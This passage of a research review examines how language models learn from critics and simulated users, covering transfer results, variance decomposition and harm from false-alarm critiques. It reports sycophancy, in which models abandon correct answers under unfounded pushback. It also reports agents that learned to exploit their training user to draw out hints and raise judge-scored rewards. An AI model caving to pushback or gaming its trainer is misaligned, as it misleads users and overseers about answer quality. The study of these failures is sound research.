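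Klissarov and colleagues found the same pattern when they moved from mathematics to code with Gemma. They then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics alone and tested it with a critic on three other subjects. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Task | Untrained | Reinforcement learning on single answers | RL2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (puzzles with coloured grids) | 20.47 | 20.47 | 23.56 |
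| Codeforces (programming) | 33.33 | 32.77 | 37.03 |
| Linguini (puzzles about language) | 42.00 | 42.35 | 56.00 |
| Average | 31.93 | 31.86 | 38.86 |

RL2F raised the average by 6.9 points, while training on single answers had almost no effect. RL2F's lead therefore can't be due only to single-answer training making a model repeat itself.

Two thirds of the average gain comes from Linguini, which is some evidence that RL2F did more than teach the model to retry better. Cupiał and colleagues found that retrying without critiques helped least on Linguini and considerably more on Codeforces. If RL2F had mainly improved retrying, its largest gain would probably have been on Codeforces, but the gain there was only 3.7 points.

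Linguini was also the task where giving the critic the answer helped most. RL2F may therefore have made the model better at getting information from a critic that has it, which is the skill the method is meant to teach. It could also have made the model better at noticing hints the critic gives away by accident. The leak checks that Klissarov and colleagues describe can't rule that out, because they used models without this training.

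The compared models have different weights, and the table gives only one score per task, so some of the improvement could come from better first attempts rather than better use of critiques. Also, the known change is in the subject of the critiques. A policy that can use critiques from the same kind of tutor in a new subject might still struggle with a critic that explains things differently.

### Problems revealed one piece at a time

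The Lost in Conversation benchmark splits a problem statement into pieces, which a simulated user reveals one per turn. The conversation ends when the model answers correctly or fails after receiving the last piece. Cook and colleagues used the benchmark to test Gemma after training on complete mathematics problems. The simulated user differs from the training critic in both style and knowledge. It supplies missing parts of the question, whereas the training critic used a known solution to correct mistakes.

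| Training | Mathematics, complete | Mathematics, in pieces | Code, complete | Code, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 62.7 | 76.3 | 51.5 |
| Supervised, single answers | 92.5 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 48.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, single answers | 94.4 | 63.7 | 77.1 | 51.6 |
| Supervised, conversations | 93.2 | 67.1 | 75.8 | 53.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, conversations | 94.1 | 69.9 | 76.2 | 54.8 |

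Two models were trained with reinforcement learning, one on conversations and one on single answers. When math problems were given in pieces, the first scored 69.9% and the second 63.7%. They scored almost the same on complete problems, so the difference comes from how the model handles the conversation. Supervised training on successful conversations also helped.

The gain on code was smaller. The two reinforcement learning methods scored 54.8% and 51.6%, each with a 95% confidence interval of about ±2 points. The 3.2-point difference is only slightly larger than its uncertainty of about 2.8 points. All the training was on mathematics, so this test changed the subject as well as the critic.

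Giving the untrained model a problem in pieces lowered its accuracy by 29.3 points on mathematics and 24.8 on code. Most of this loss remained after reinforcement learning on conversations, with drops of 24.2 and 21.4 points.

These results support the view that the model learned a fairly broad skill of changing its answer when new information arrives. Training never required it to wait for a missing fact, yet it got better at handling facts that arrived late. More varied attempts are a less convincing explanation for this improvement than they were in the tests with a tutor, because a model usually can't solve a problem by varying its answers when it lacks the necessary facts. But the simulated user doesn't judge the answers, so the test provides little evidence about whether the model can understand an unfamiliar critic's diagnosis of a mistake.

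### Ten tasks without a critic

Klissarov and colleagues also tested the trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten tasks that take several turns but involve no critic.

| Task | Untrained | Reinforcement learning on single answers | RL2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 21.33 | 12.15 | 18.67 |
| Circuit decoding | 17.92 | 31.85 | 26.42 |
| Eliciting user preferences | 29.32 | 27.40 | 32.50 |
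| Maze navigation | 75.00 | 78.35 | 87.50 |
| Movie recommendations | 69.34 | 68.22 | 69.61 |
| Only Connect Wall (grouping words) | 53.00 | 44.75 | 72.00 |
| Poker | 36.82 | 36.95 | 38.71 |
| Twenty Questions | 91.75 | 91.60 | 95.50 |
| Word chaining | 36.50 | 34.68 | 35.50 |
| Wordle | 56.72 | 57.42 | 59.03 |

The averages in the paper are 46.92 for the untrained model, 46.54 after training on single answers and 51.65 after RL2F. The scores for the ten tasks actually average 48.8, 48.3 and 53.5, but RL2F's lead over the untrained model is 4.7 or 4.8 points either way.

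RL2F did worse than the untrained model on code editing and word chaining. On circuit decoding, it did worse than the model trained on single answers. Grouping words, navigating mazes and decoding circuits account for 84% of RL2F's total improvement over the untrained model, and the average improvement on the other seven tasks is 1.1 points.

Training on mathematical conversations evidently changed how the model behaves in some long interactions. However, the results do not show whether the skill carries over to new critics, because in these tasks the model responds to the environment, not a critic. In Wordle, for instance, the model receives only a row of letters coloured according to fixed rules, with no explanation of what was wrong with its guess or suggestion of a better one. Without a critic, feedback-specific gain cannot be measured, so neither transfer ratio is defined.

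### How much of the gain depends on the policy

If using feedback is a general skill, a policy that gains a lot from one critic should gain a lot from others. The 169 pairs tested by Cupiał and colleagues make it possible to check this for thirteen models without special training. Write $g_{pc}$ for the gain of policy $p$ over ten attempts with critic $c$, including the gain from retrying. It can be divided into parts:

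$$g_{pc} = \mu + \alpha_p + \beta_c + \varepsilon_{pc}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average gain over all pairs, $\alpha_p$ is how far the policy's average lies above or below it, and $\beta_c$ is the same for the critic. The remainder $\varepsilon_{pc}$ covers noise and any effect specific to that pair. Because every policy was paired with every critic, the shares of the total variation due to the policy, the critic and the remainder add up to 100%.

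Cupiał and colleagues write that, depending on the task, the policy's identity explains 77.1% to 96.5% of the variation in gain and the critic's identity explains 1.3% to 12.4%. Their detailed results differ slightly from these ranges. The first two columns below come from the detailed results, and the last column shows the remaining variation.

| Task | Policy (%) | Critic (%) | Remainder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
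| Omni-MATH | 85.8 | 9.3 | 4.9 |
| Codeforces | 82.7 | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| Linguini | 79.9 | 13.2 | 6.9 |
| ARC-AGI | 96.3 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

The policy's large share suggests a general skill, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the gains include improvement from retrying. A policy that improves a lot by retrying will have a large gain with every critic, even if it ignores the critiques.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. On Omni-MATH, gains from retrying alone ranged from 7.4 to 49.6 points across the thirteen policies, with a standard deviation of 10.4. For a given policy, the best critic led to a final accuracy 15.8 points higher than the worst, on average. With thirteen critics, a gap of that size corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.7. If every policy had used critiques equally well, its identity would still have explained about

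$$\frac{10.4^2}{10.4^2 + 4.7^2} \approx 83\%$$

of the variation, close to the 85.8% that Cupiał and colleagues found. The same calculation gives 87% for Codeforces and 75% for Linguini. Differences in retrying could therefore produce almost the whole effect. Repeating the analysis with each policy's retry gain subtracted would show how much of it comes from using feedback.

The remainder is more informative because retrying adds the same amount to a policy's gain with every critic, so it can't make particular critics suit particular policies. If policies could use only certain critics well, the remainder would be much larger than the critic's share. It is smaller on three of the four tasks, even though it also includes noise, so critics that help one policy tend to help others. On Omni-MATH, Gemma 4 26B was the best critic for ten of the thirteen policies, including Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS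 models.

Models also had no evident advantage in reading their own critiques. A model was its own best critic in only three of 51 combinations of policy and task, about as often as chance would predict with thirteen critics. Untrained models can apparently read one another's critiques without much difficulty. Several could similarly use advice from the critic that Polezhaev and colleagues trained.

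A policy's final accuracy still depends heavily on which critic it is paired with. The gap between the best and worst critics averaged 9.0 points on ARC-AGI and 16.3 on Codeforces.

None of this shows that training produces a general skill, because untrained models haven't been trained with any particular critic. Months of training with a single critic could make a model better at using that critic's feedback than other critics', a difference not seen in the untrained models.

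### Simulated users and real people

Few studies train a model with one source of messages and test it with another, and most of those use simulated users rather than critics. A simulated user is a language model that plays the person in a conversation. Its messages include some criticism, but also requests, added details and answers to questions. No published experiment appears to train a model on model-written critiques and then measure its feedback-specific gain on critiques written by people.

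The experiment closest to testing transfer to new critics is by Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO in conversations of up to five turns, changing only the simulated user between copies. One user was an ordinary language model instructed to play a person. Another started from the same weights but was trained further on messages that people had sent to chatbots. Two language models scored each conversation, and their scores were the reward.

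The researchers then tested each assistant with users it had not trained with, including a second user model trained on messages from a different period. The table gives the judges' scores out of 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-playing user | Trained with the user based on real messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Based on real messages | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
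| Second model based on real messages | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the role-playing user gained 20.0 points over the untrained assistant with that user, but only 11.9, about 60% as much, with the second model based on real messages. The assistant trained with the more realistic user gained 21.6 points with that user and 21.7 with the second model. It also did slightly better than the first assistant with the role-playing user. The choice of training partner can therefore affect how well the results carry over, although these figures measure total improvement rather than the gain specific to feedback.

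In a study with 283 people, each participant worked on a piece of writing for at least five turns and chose between replies from two assistants at every turn. The assistant trained with the realistic user won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant. The one trained with the role-playing user won 50.6%, which is no better than chance, despite its 60% result with another simulated user.

Part of that discrepancy may come from the scoring. The judges in the tests with simulated users had also supplied the training rewards, so an assistant could have learned to raise their scores in ways people don't care about. The participants also did only writing tasks. Still, the simulated user made a difference, because both assistants trained with the same judges and only one improved for people.

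Suh and colleagues attribute the failure to how predictable and cooperative role-playing models are. Real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. Giving the role-playing model varied personalities helped, but not enough to match the simulated user based on real messages. Making it larger produced no significant gain. Cook and colleagues also found that a stronger training critic made little difference. Together, these results suggest that variety and realism in training matter more than the strength of the training partner.

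A single simulated user can also be too predictable. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes agents trained with a simulated user at two sampling temperatures. Training reward rose faster and higher at the low temperature, which makes the user's wording more uniform. However, tests with GPT-4.1 as the user showed that the agent had learned to exploit the simulated user it trained with, for instance by phrasing messages in ways that drew out extra hints. A model trained with a critic that has fixed habits could learn to exploit it in the same way, and tests with that critic would not reveal the problem.

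In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to imitate users, including awkward behaviour such as changing the requirements along the way, judging by unstated criteria and refusing to clarify. Agents trained with this model did better across eight environments than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. They did better with all nine user models used in the tests, none of which had been used in training. This is the broadest evidence that agents can learn to work with new partners, though all nine were models rather than people.

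The difficulty of the new partner also matters. Phan and colleagues tested the same GPT-5.5 agent on customer service tasks with different users. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people, but 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when leading language models played the user. A policy could therefore score much lower with people than with its training partner even if it kept everything it learned.

In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained agents with Qwen3-32B as the user and found that what the agents learned carried over when GPT-4o played the user. In some tests, the agents scored higher with real people than with simulated users. The researchers attributed this to the helpful guidance that people gave. But such guidance would presumably help an untrained agent too, so a high score with people is not enough to show that the training carried over.

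*Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control*, a 2024 robotics paper, tests how well a model responds to human feedback before and after training. The researchers trained PaLM 2 on sessions in which people had taught robots by correcting them in words. On new tasks, the success rate of non-expert teachers rose by 26.9%, and the average number of corrections they needed fell from 2.4 to 1.9. A model can therefore learn to take correction from people more efficiently. But the training corrections also came from people, so it is unclear whether training on critiques from models would have had the same effect.

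## What happens when the critic is wrong

Many of the critics described so far could see a solution or test results. Users and reviewing models often can't, and they sometimes raise false alarms, reporting errors in correct answers. A critique can also misdiagnose a real error by giving the wrong cause or a bad repair. The usual training set-ups expose a policy to misdiagnoses but not to false alarms.

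### Critiques that only follow mistakes

Klissarov et al., Cook et al. and Li et al. train policies with a critic that comments only after an automatic checker has rejected the policy's work. A policy trained this way could learn that any critique means it has made a mistake, whatever the critique says.

The reward would reinforce this lesson. If the policy repeats an answer that has just received a critique, the checker rejects it again, so the policy is never rewarded for keeping its answer. Training can still teach the policy to question a suggested repair, since it fails when it follows bad advice and succeeds when it finds its own repair, but training can't teach it to question whether there was an error at all.

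This selection effect is an inference from the training design, not an experimental finding, and it should be weaker in some methods. In Li and colleagues' method, the policy doesn't see its earlier answers in full when it reads a critique, so it has little of them to abandon. Zhang and colleagues update the policy on the original question alone, which doesn't directly reinforce any reaction to critiques. When Song and colleagues train self-critique, they let the exchange continue after a correct answer, so the policy can lose reward by replacing that answer with a wrong one.

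A direct test would train two copies of a policy on the same conversations, add critiques of correct answers for one of them, and then expose both to false alarms. No published experiment appears to do this. Klissarov and colleagues raise the risk of sycophancy (agreeing with a person against the evidence) but don't test for it. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained on critiques may learn to follow them indiscriminately.

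### Answers fixed minus answers spoiled

The net effect of one round of revision is the number of wrong answers fixed minus the number of right answers spoiled. Let $p$ be the share of first attempts that are right. The critic flags a share $h$ of the wrong answers, and the policy fixes a share $f$ of those. The critic also flags a share $a$ of the right answers, and the policy spoils a share $s$ of those. The change in accuracy is

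$$\Delta = (1-p)\,h f - p\,a s$$

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. The critic flags 60% of the 30 wrong answers, and the policy fixes 40% of those 18, a gain of 7.2. The critic also flags 20% of the 70 right answers, and the policy spoils 80% of those 14, a loss of 11.2. The round of critique and revision lowers the number of right answers from 70 to 66.

This critic is three times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one, but 14 of its 32 critiques (44%) are false alarms because most of the answers it checks are right. These false alarms would mislead a policy that treats every critique as proof of a mistake.

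The result also depends on how good the policy already is. With the same four rates and only 30 right answers, the round would add 12. The break-even point is a first-attempt accuracy of 60%, so the same critic helps on hard problems and does harm on easy ones. If the rates stay constant, repeated rounds move accuracy towards that point from either side:

$$p_\infty = \frac{hf}{hf + as} = \frac{0.24}{0.24 + 0.16} = 0.6$$

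Xie and colleagues simulate revision in similar terms. With their weak critic, the policy fixes 15% of wrong answers and spoils 30% of right ones in each round, so accuracy would eventually settle at 33%. With their strong critic, it fixes 30% and spoils 10%, so accuracy would settle at 75%.

Training affected by the selection effect could raise both $f$ and $s$. A test that stops at the first correct answer would show only the rise in $f$.

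A critic's prompt can also cause false alarms. Cupiał and colleagues tell their critic to "identify the most important mistake", which is reasonable when a checker has already rejected the answer. Without a checker, the critic would have to find fault with every answer. In the example above, if the policy fixed 40% of the wrong answers and spoiled only 20% of the right ones, it would gain 12 correct answers and lose 14.

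### Measured damage in programming

Xie and colleagues report how often revision fixed a wrong program and how often it spoiled a correct one, for their programming critic, CTRL, and several other critics. Qwen2.5-Coder wrote and revised the programs. All figures are percentages of all problems, so accuracy after revision equals accuracy before it, plus the share fixed, minus the share spoiled.

| Problems, critic and rounds | Before | Fixed | Spoiled | After |
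|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, untrained critic, one | 7.88 | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| CodeContests, GPT-4o, one | 7.88 | 4.85 | 2.06 | 10.67 |
| CodeContests, CTRL after supervised training only, one | 7.88 | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 |
| CodeContests, CTRL, one | 7.88 | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 |
| MBPP+, GPT-4o, one | 77.83 | 3.81 | 4.18 | 77.46 |
| MBPP+, GPT-4o, five | 77.83 | 4.34 | 7.57 | 74.60 |
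| MBPP+, CTRL, five | 77.83 | 3.23 | 2.38 | 78.68 |

With the supervised critic, the policy broke 38% of its correct programs on CodeContests. That was only 3.03% of all programs, because just 7.88% were correct to begin with. Reinforcement learning reduced the share of correct programs broken to 11%.

On MBPP+, which has easier problems, GPT-4o's critiques lowered the policy's score by 3.2 points over five rounds. The policy fixed about 20% of its wrong programs and broke only about 10% of its right ones, but the score fell because it had three and a half times as many right programs as wrong ones.

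Reinforcement learning probably reduced the damage because a critic gets no reward when its comments lead the policy to break a working program. Better judgement of correctness doesn't explain the change, since the supervised critic and the final critic had almost equal average F1 scores of 68.6 and 69.1 out of 100 (F1 penalises both missed cases and false identifications). Examples of brief praise for correct programs were not enough either, because the supervised critic had already learned from them.

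Test results gave even better protection. When the untrained model could read them before writing its critique, the policy broke no correct programs.

### Pushback without reasons

A false alarm can do damage even if it contains no argument. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the products of chemical reactions. They then replied to its answers with a fixed message, whether or not the answer was right, and compared the results with those from a neutral request to review the answer.

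The model was first trained to imitate a larger model's explanations, then its own correct answers. The third and last stage was preference optimisation, which makes a right answer more likely relative to a wrong one. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Message | After imitation of the larger model | After training on its own answers | After preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
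| There may be an issue | −0.3 | −0.7 | −2.1 |
| An evaluator marked it wrong | −3.2 | −3.7 | −8.7 |
| It is wrong | −3.7 | −4.1 | −9.2 |

When told it was wrong, the model abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers, depending on the stage, and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. The loss was larger after the last stage partly because the model had more right answers to lose, but it also doubled as a share of accuracy after a neutral review, from 11% to 22%.

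None of the three stages included feedback on the model's answers in conversation, so a model can become more sensitive to pushback without any selection effect. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) also concludes that preference training can spread sycophancy, depending on which model generates the training data. A study of critique training therefore needs a control model trained on single answers to show whether the critiques caused any increase in caving to pushback.

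That paper's set-up would suit such a study. It starts with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model under test answers correctly, then challenges each answer with 11 different messages of varying force, so any change of answer is from right to wrong. The measure can't detect a model's failure to correct a wrong answer, though, because a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score.

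A critique's form can matter as much as its accuracy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Kim and Khashabi in which a rebuttal swayed models more when it came as a follow-up message than when they compared the same two positions side by side. Detailed reasoning made models more likely to accept a rebuttal, even when its conclusion was wrong, and casual remarks swayed them more than formal critiques. A mistaken critic is thus more dangerous when it is confident and detailed, and a user's offhand objection may do more harm than a formal review.

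*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that training on human preferences increases sycophancy when agreeable answers are overrepresented among those with high rewards. Training with a checker doesn't reward agreement directly, but agreeable answers could still be overrepresented among the rewarded ones in the conversations of Klissarov and colleagues. Their critic knows the solution and comments only on errors, so agreeing with it usually accompanies success.

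### How wrong feedback can be and still teach

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, set out conditions under which a learner can succeed from comments alone. In their model, the learner repeatedly chooses an action $a$ and receives a comment $o$, but never sees its reward. It considers a set of hypotheses, each of which is a description of the task that determines both the rewards and the comments. One of them is true. Their guarantee rests on three assumptions:

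1. The learner can work out from any hypothesis how much reward each action would earn.
2. The learner can check whether a comment fits a hypothesis $\eta$. A loss $\ell(a,o,\eta)$ is 0 if it fits and positive otherwise.
3. The feedback is unbiased. If $\eta$ is true and $f_\eta(a)$ is the resulting distribution of comments on action $a$, then no other hypothesis fits those comments better on average:

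$$\eta \in \arg\min_{\eta'}\; \mathbb{E}_{o \sim f_\eta(a)}\big[\ell(a,o,\eta')\big]$$

Unbiased feedback can still contain mistakes. Suppose a critic judges answers right or wrong and errs at random 20% of the time, and a hypothesis incurs a loss of 1 whenever the verdict contradicts it. The true hypothesis has an average loss of 0.2 and the false one 0.8, so the learner will identify the true hypothesis given enough verdicts. But suppose the critic rejects nine out of ten correct proofs that use an unfamiliar method. For those proofs, the true hypothesis has an average loss of 0.9 and the false one 0.1, so more feedback would only make the learner more certain of the false one.

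Under these assumptions, the total regret of Xu and colleagues' algorithm (the reward lost by not always choosing the best action) grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds. The average loss per round therefore shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds. This guarantee is of little use in a four-turn conversation, where a critic may also repeat the same mistake every time.

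The guarantee fails in different ways when its assumptions don't hold. If comments are unrelated to rewards, learning is provably impossible. If comments are random text, the paper's measure of difficulty is infinite, so the bound is uninformative. A learner that can't interpret comments can't use them to rule out hypotheses, and biased feedback may lead a learner to rule out the true hypothesis. The theory tolerates small errors in the first and third assumptions.

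In these terms, the selection effect is a fault in how the learner interprets critiques. A policy trained only on critiques of wrong answers will treat any critique as proof that its answer is wrong. This holds for the training critic but not for one that sometimes objects to correct answers. Xu and colleagues also observe that language models often accept an answer stated outright and act on it without working through the rest of the problem. This saves effort when the critic is right, but it can lead the model to adopt the critic's error when the critic is wrong.

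### Training on good and bad feedback

The most direct remedy is to train a model on both cases where it should give way and cases where it should not. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models debate trivia questions. The models wrote several replies at each turn, and each reply earned points for giving a right answer and for leading to right answers later. The researchers then used preference optimisation to train a model to favour the higher-scoring of two replies. The better reply defends a right answer in some pairs and gives up a wrong one in others.

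The researchers compared training on a balanced mixture of pairs with training on only one kind. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B, in percent. The middle columns come from a test in which half the dialogues push the model away from a right answer and half push it towards one.

| Training | Misinformation adopted | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy before and after "Are you sure?" |
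|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 54.5 | 61.5 | 73.1 → 40.1 |
| Accepting only | 85.8 | 41.7 | 66.2 | 65.2 → 55.7 |
| Resisting only | 15.1 | 50.7 | 13.7 | 43.9 → 43.5 |
| Balanced | 22.7 | 80.4 | 68.7 | 73.2 → 73.4 |

Balanced training improved every measure. A model trained only to resist critiques could hardly be corrected, and in some runs it refused to answer questions at all.

Training only to accept is the closest published test of the selection effect, because the model learns only from cases in which giving way is right. After this training, the model adopted misinformation 25 points more often. Other results are less clear. The model also kept fewer of its right answers, but the size of that drop varied widely between runs, and one of two smaller models showed no drop. When asked "Are you sure?", the model trained to accept lost less accuracy than the untrained one. One-sided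 training may make a model more likely to adopt a rival answer that someone argues for without making it more likely to drop its own answer when someone only expresses doubt.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined when a smaller model with balanced training switches answers. The model's probabilities for the two competing answers predicted the decision with 96% accuracy. The correctness of the proposed answer had no significant additional effect. The model has learned to choose the answer to which it assigns the higher probability.

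This rule works when the model is more accurate than its critic. It works less well for the teaching Klissarov and colleagues had in mind, because a critic with privileged information is most useful when the model rates the right answer as unlikely. In trivia, the model can do little except compare the critic's claim with what it has memorized. In mathematics or programming, it can rework the disputed step, but no published experiment appears to test balanced training on detailed critiques of such steps.

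Balanced training also protected a strong model from a weak partner. When Llama-3.1-70B discussed questions with the 8-billion-parameter version, their joint accuracy depended on which model went first. Before training, the worse order lowered joint accuracy by 82% of the gap between the two models' separate accuracies. After the larger model had balanced training, the drop was 18% of the gap.

### Keeping correct answers in the training data

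A simpler change would be to continue some training conversations after the policy answers correctly. The critic could praise the answer or wrongly object to it, and the reward would depend on whether the policy's final answer was still right. Training would then sometimes reward the policy for keeping its answer when the critic objects.

The evidence on mistaken critiques is indirect. Zeng and colleagues trained agents to write critiques of their own wrong steps and to imitate the correct steps, which were given a tenth of the weight. Removing the correct steps lowered one student model's success rate on customer service tasks from 60.3% to 53.2%, and raising their weight to half that of the wrong steps lowered it to 54.7%. The researchers suggest that a model trained only on mistakes gets worse at the ordinary steps that make up most of a task. They tested the agents without a critic, so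 the experiment doesn't measure resistance to a critic's false alarms.

### Checking a revision before accepting it

A system can also leave the policy unchanged and reject harmful revisions. With a perfect checker, it would keep the first answer unless the revision were better. In the example with 70 right answers, this would turn a loss of 4 into a gain of 7.2. An imperfect checker can still produce a net gain. If it accepted 90% of the revisions that fix an answer and 30% of those that spoil one, the system would gain 6.5 right answers and lose 3.4.

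Checks of this kind already protect much of the training. In a preliminary test by Zhang and colleagues, only 60% of the step-by-step critiques were valid, but their method scores each revision before training on it, so the main harm from a bad critique is a wasted attempt. Zeng and colleagues train directly on what the expert writes, without such a check. When they made the expert's critiques less reliable by withholding the task's reference actions and scoring criteria, their three smaller students' success rates on customer service tasks fell by 7.5 points on average, though all three still did better than before training.

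Once the model is in use, unit tests are a good check when they exist. CTRL instead stops revising once the critic judges the program correct, which helps only as far as that judgment is reliable. For open-ended answers, the checker is usually another language model, which may miss the same errors as the policy, as the judges of Don-Yehiya and colleagues did. Such a judge would block some of the most valuable corrections along with the harmful ones. Showing it both answers side by side, instead of presenting the critique as a rebuttal, might at least reduce the bias towards agreement that Kim and Khashabi found.
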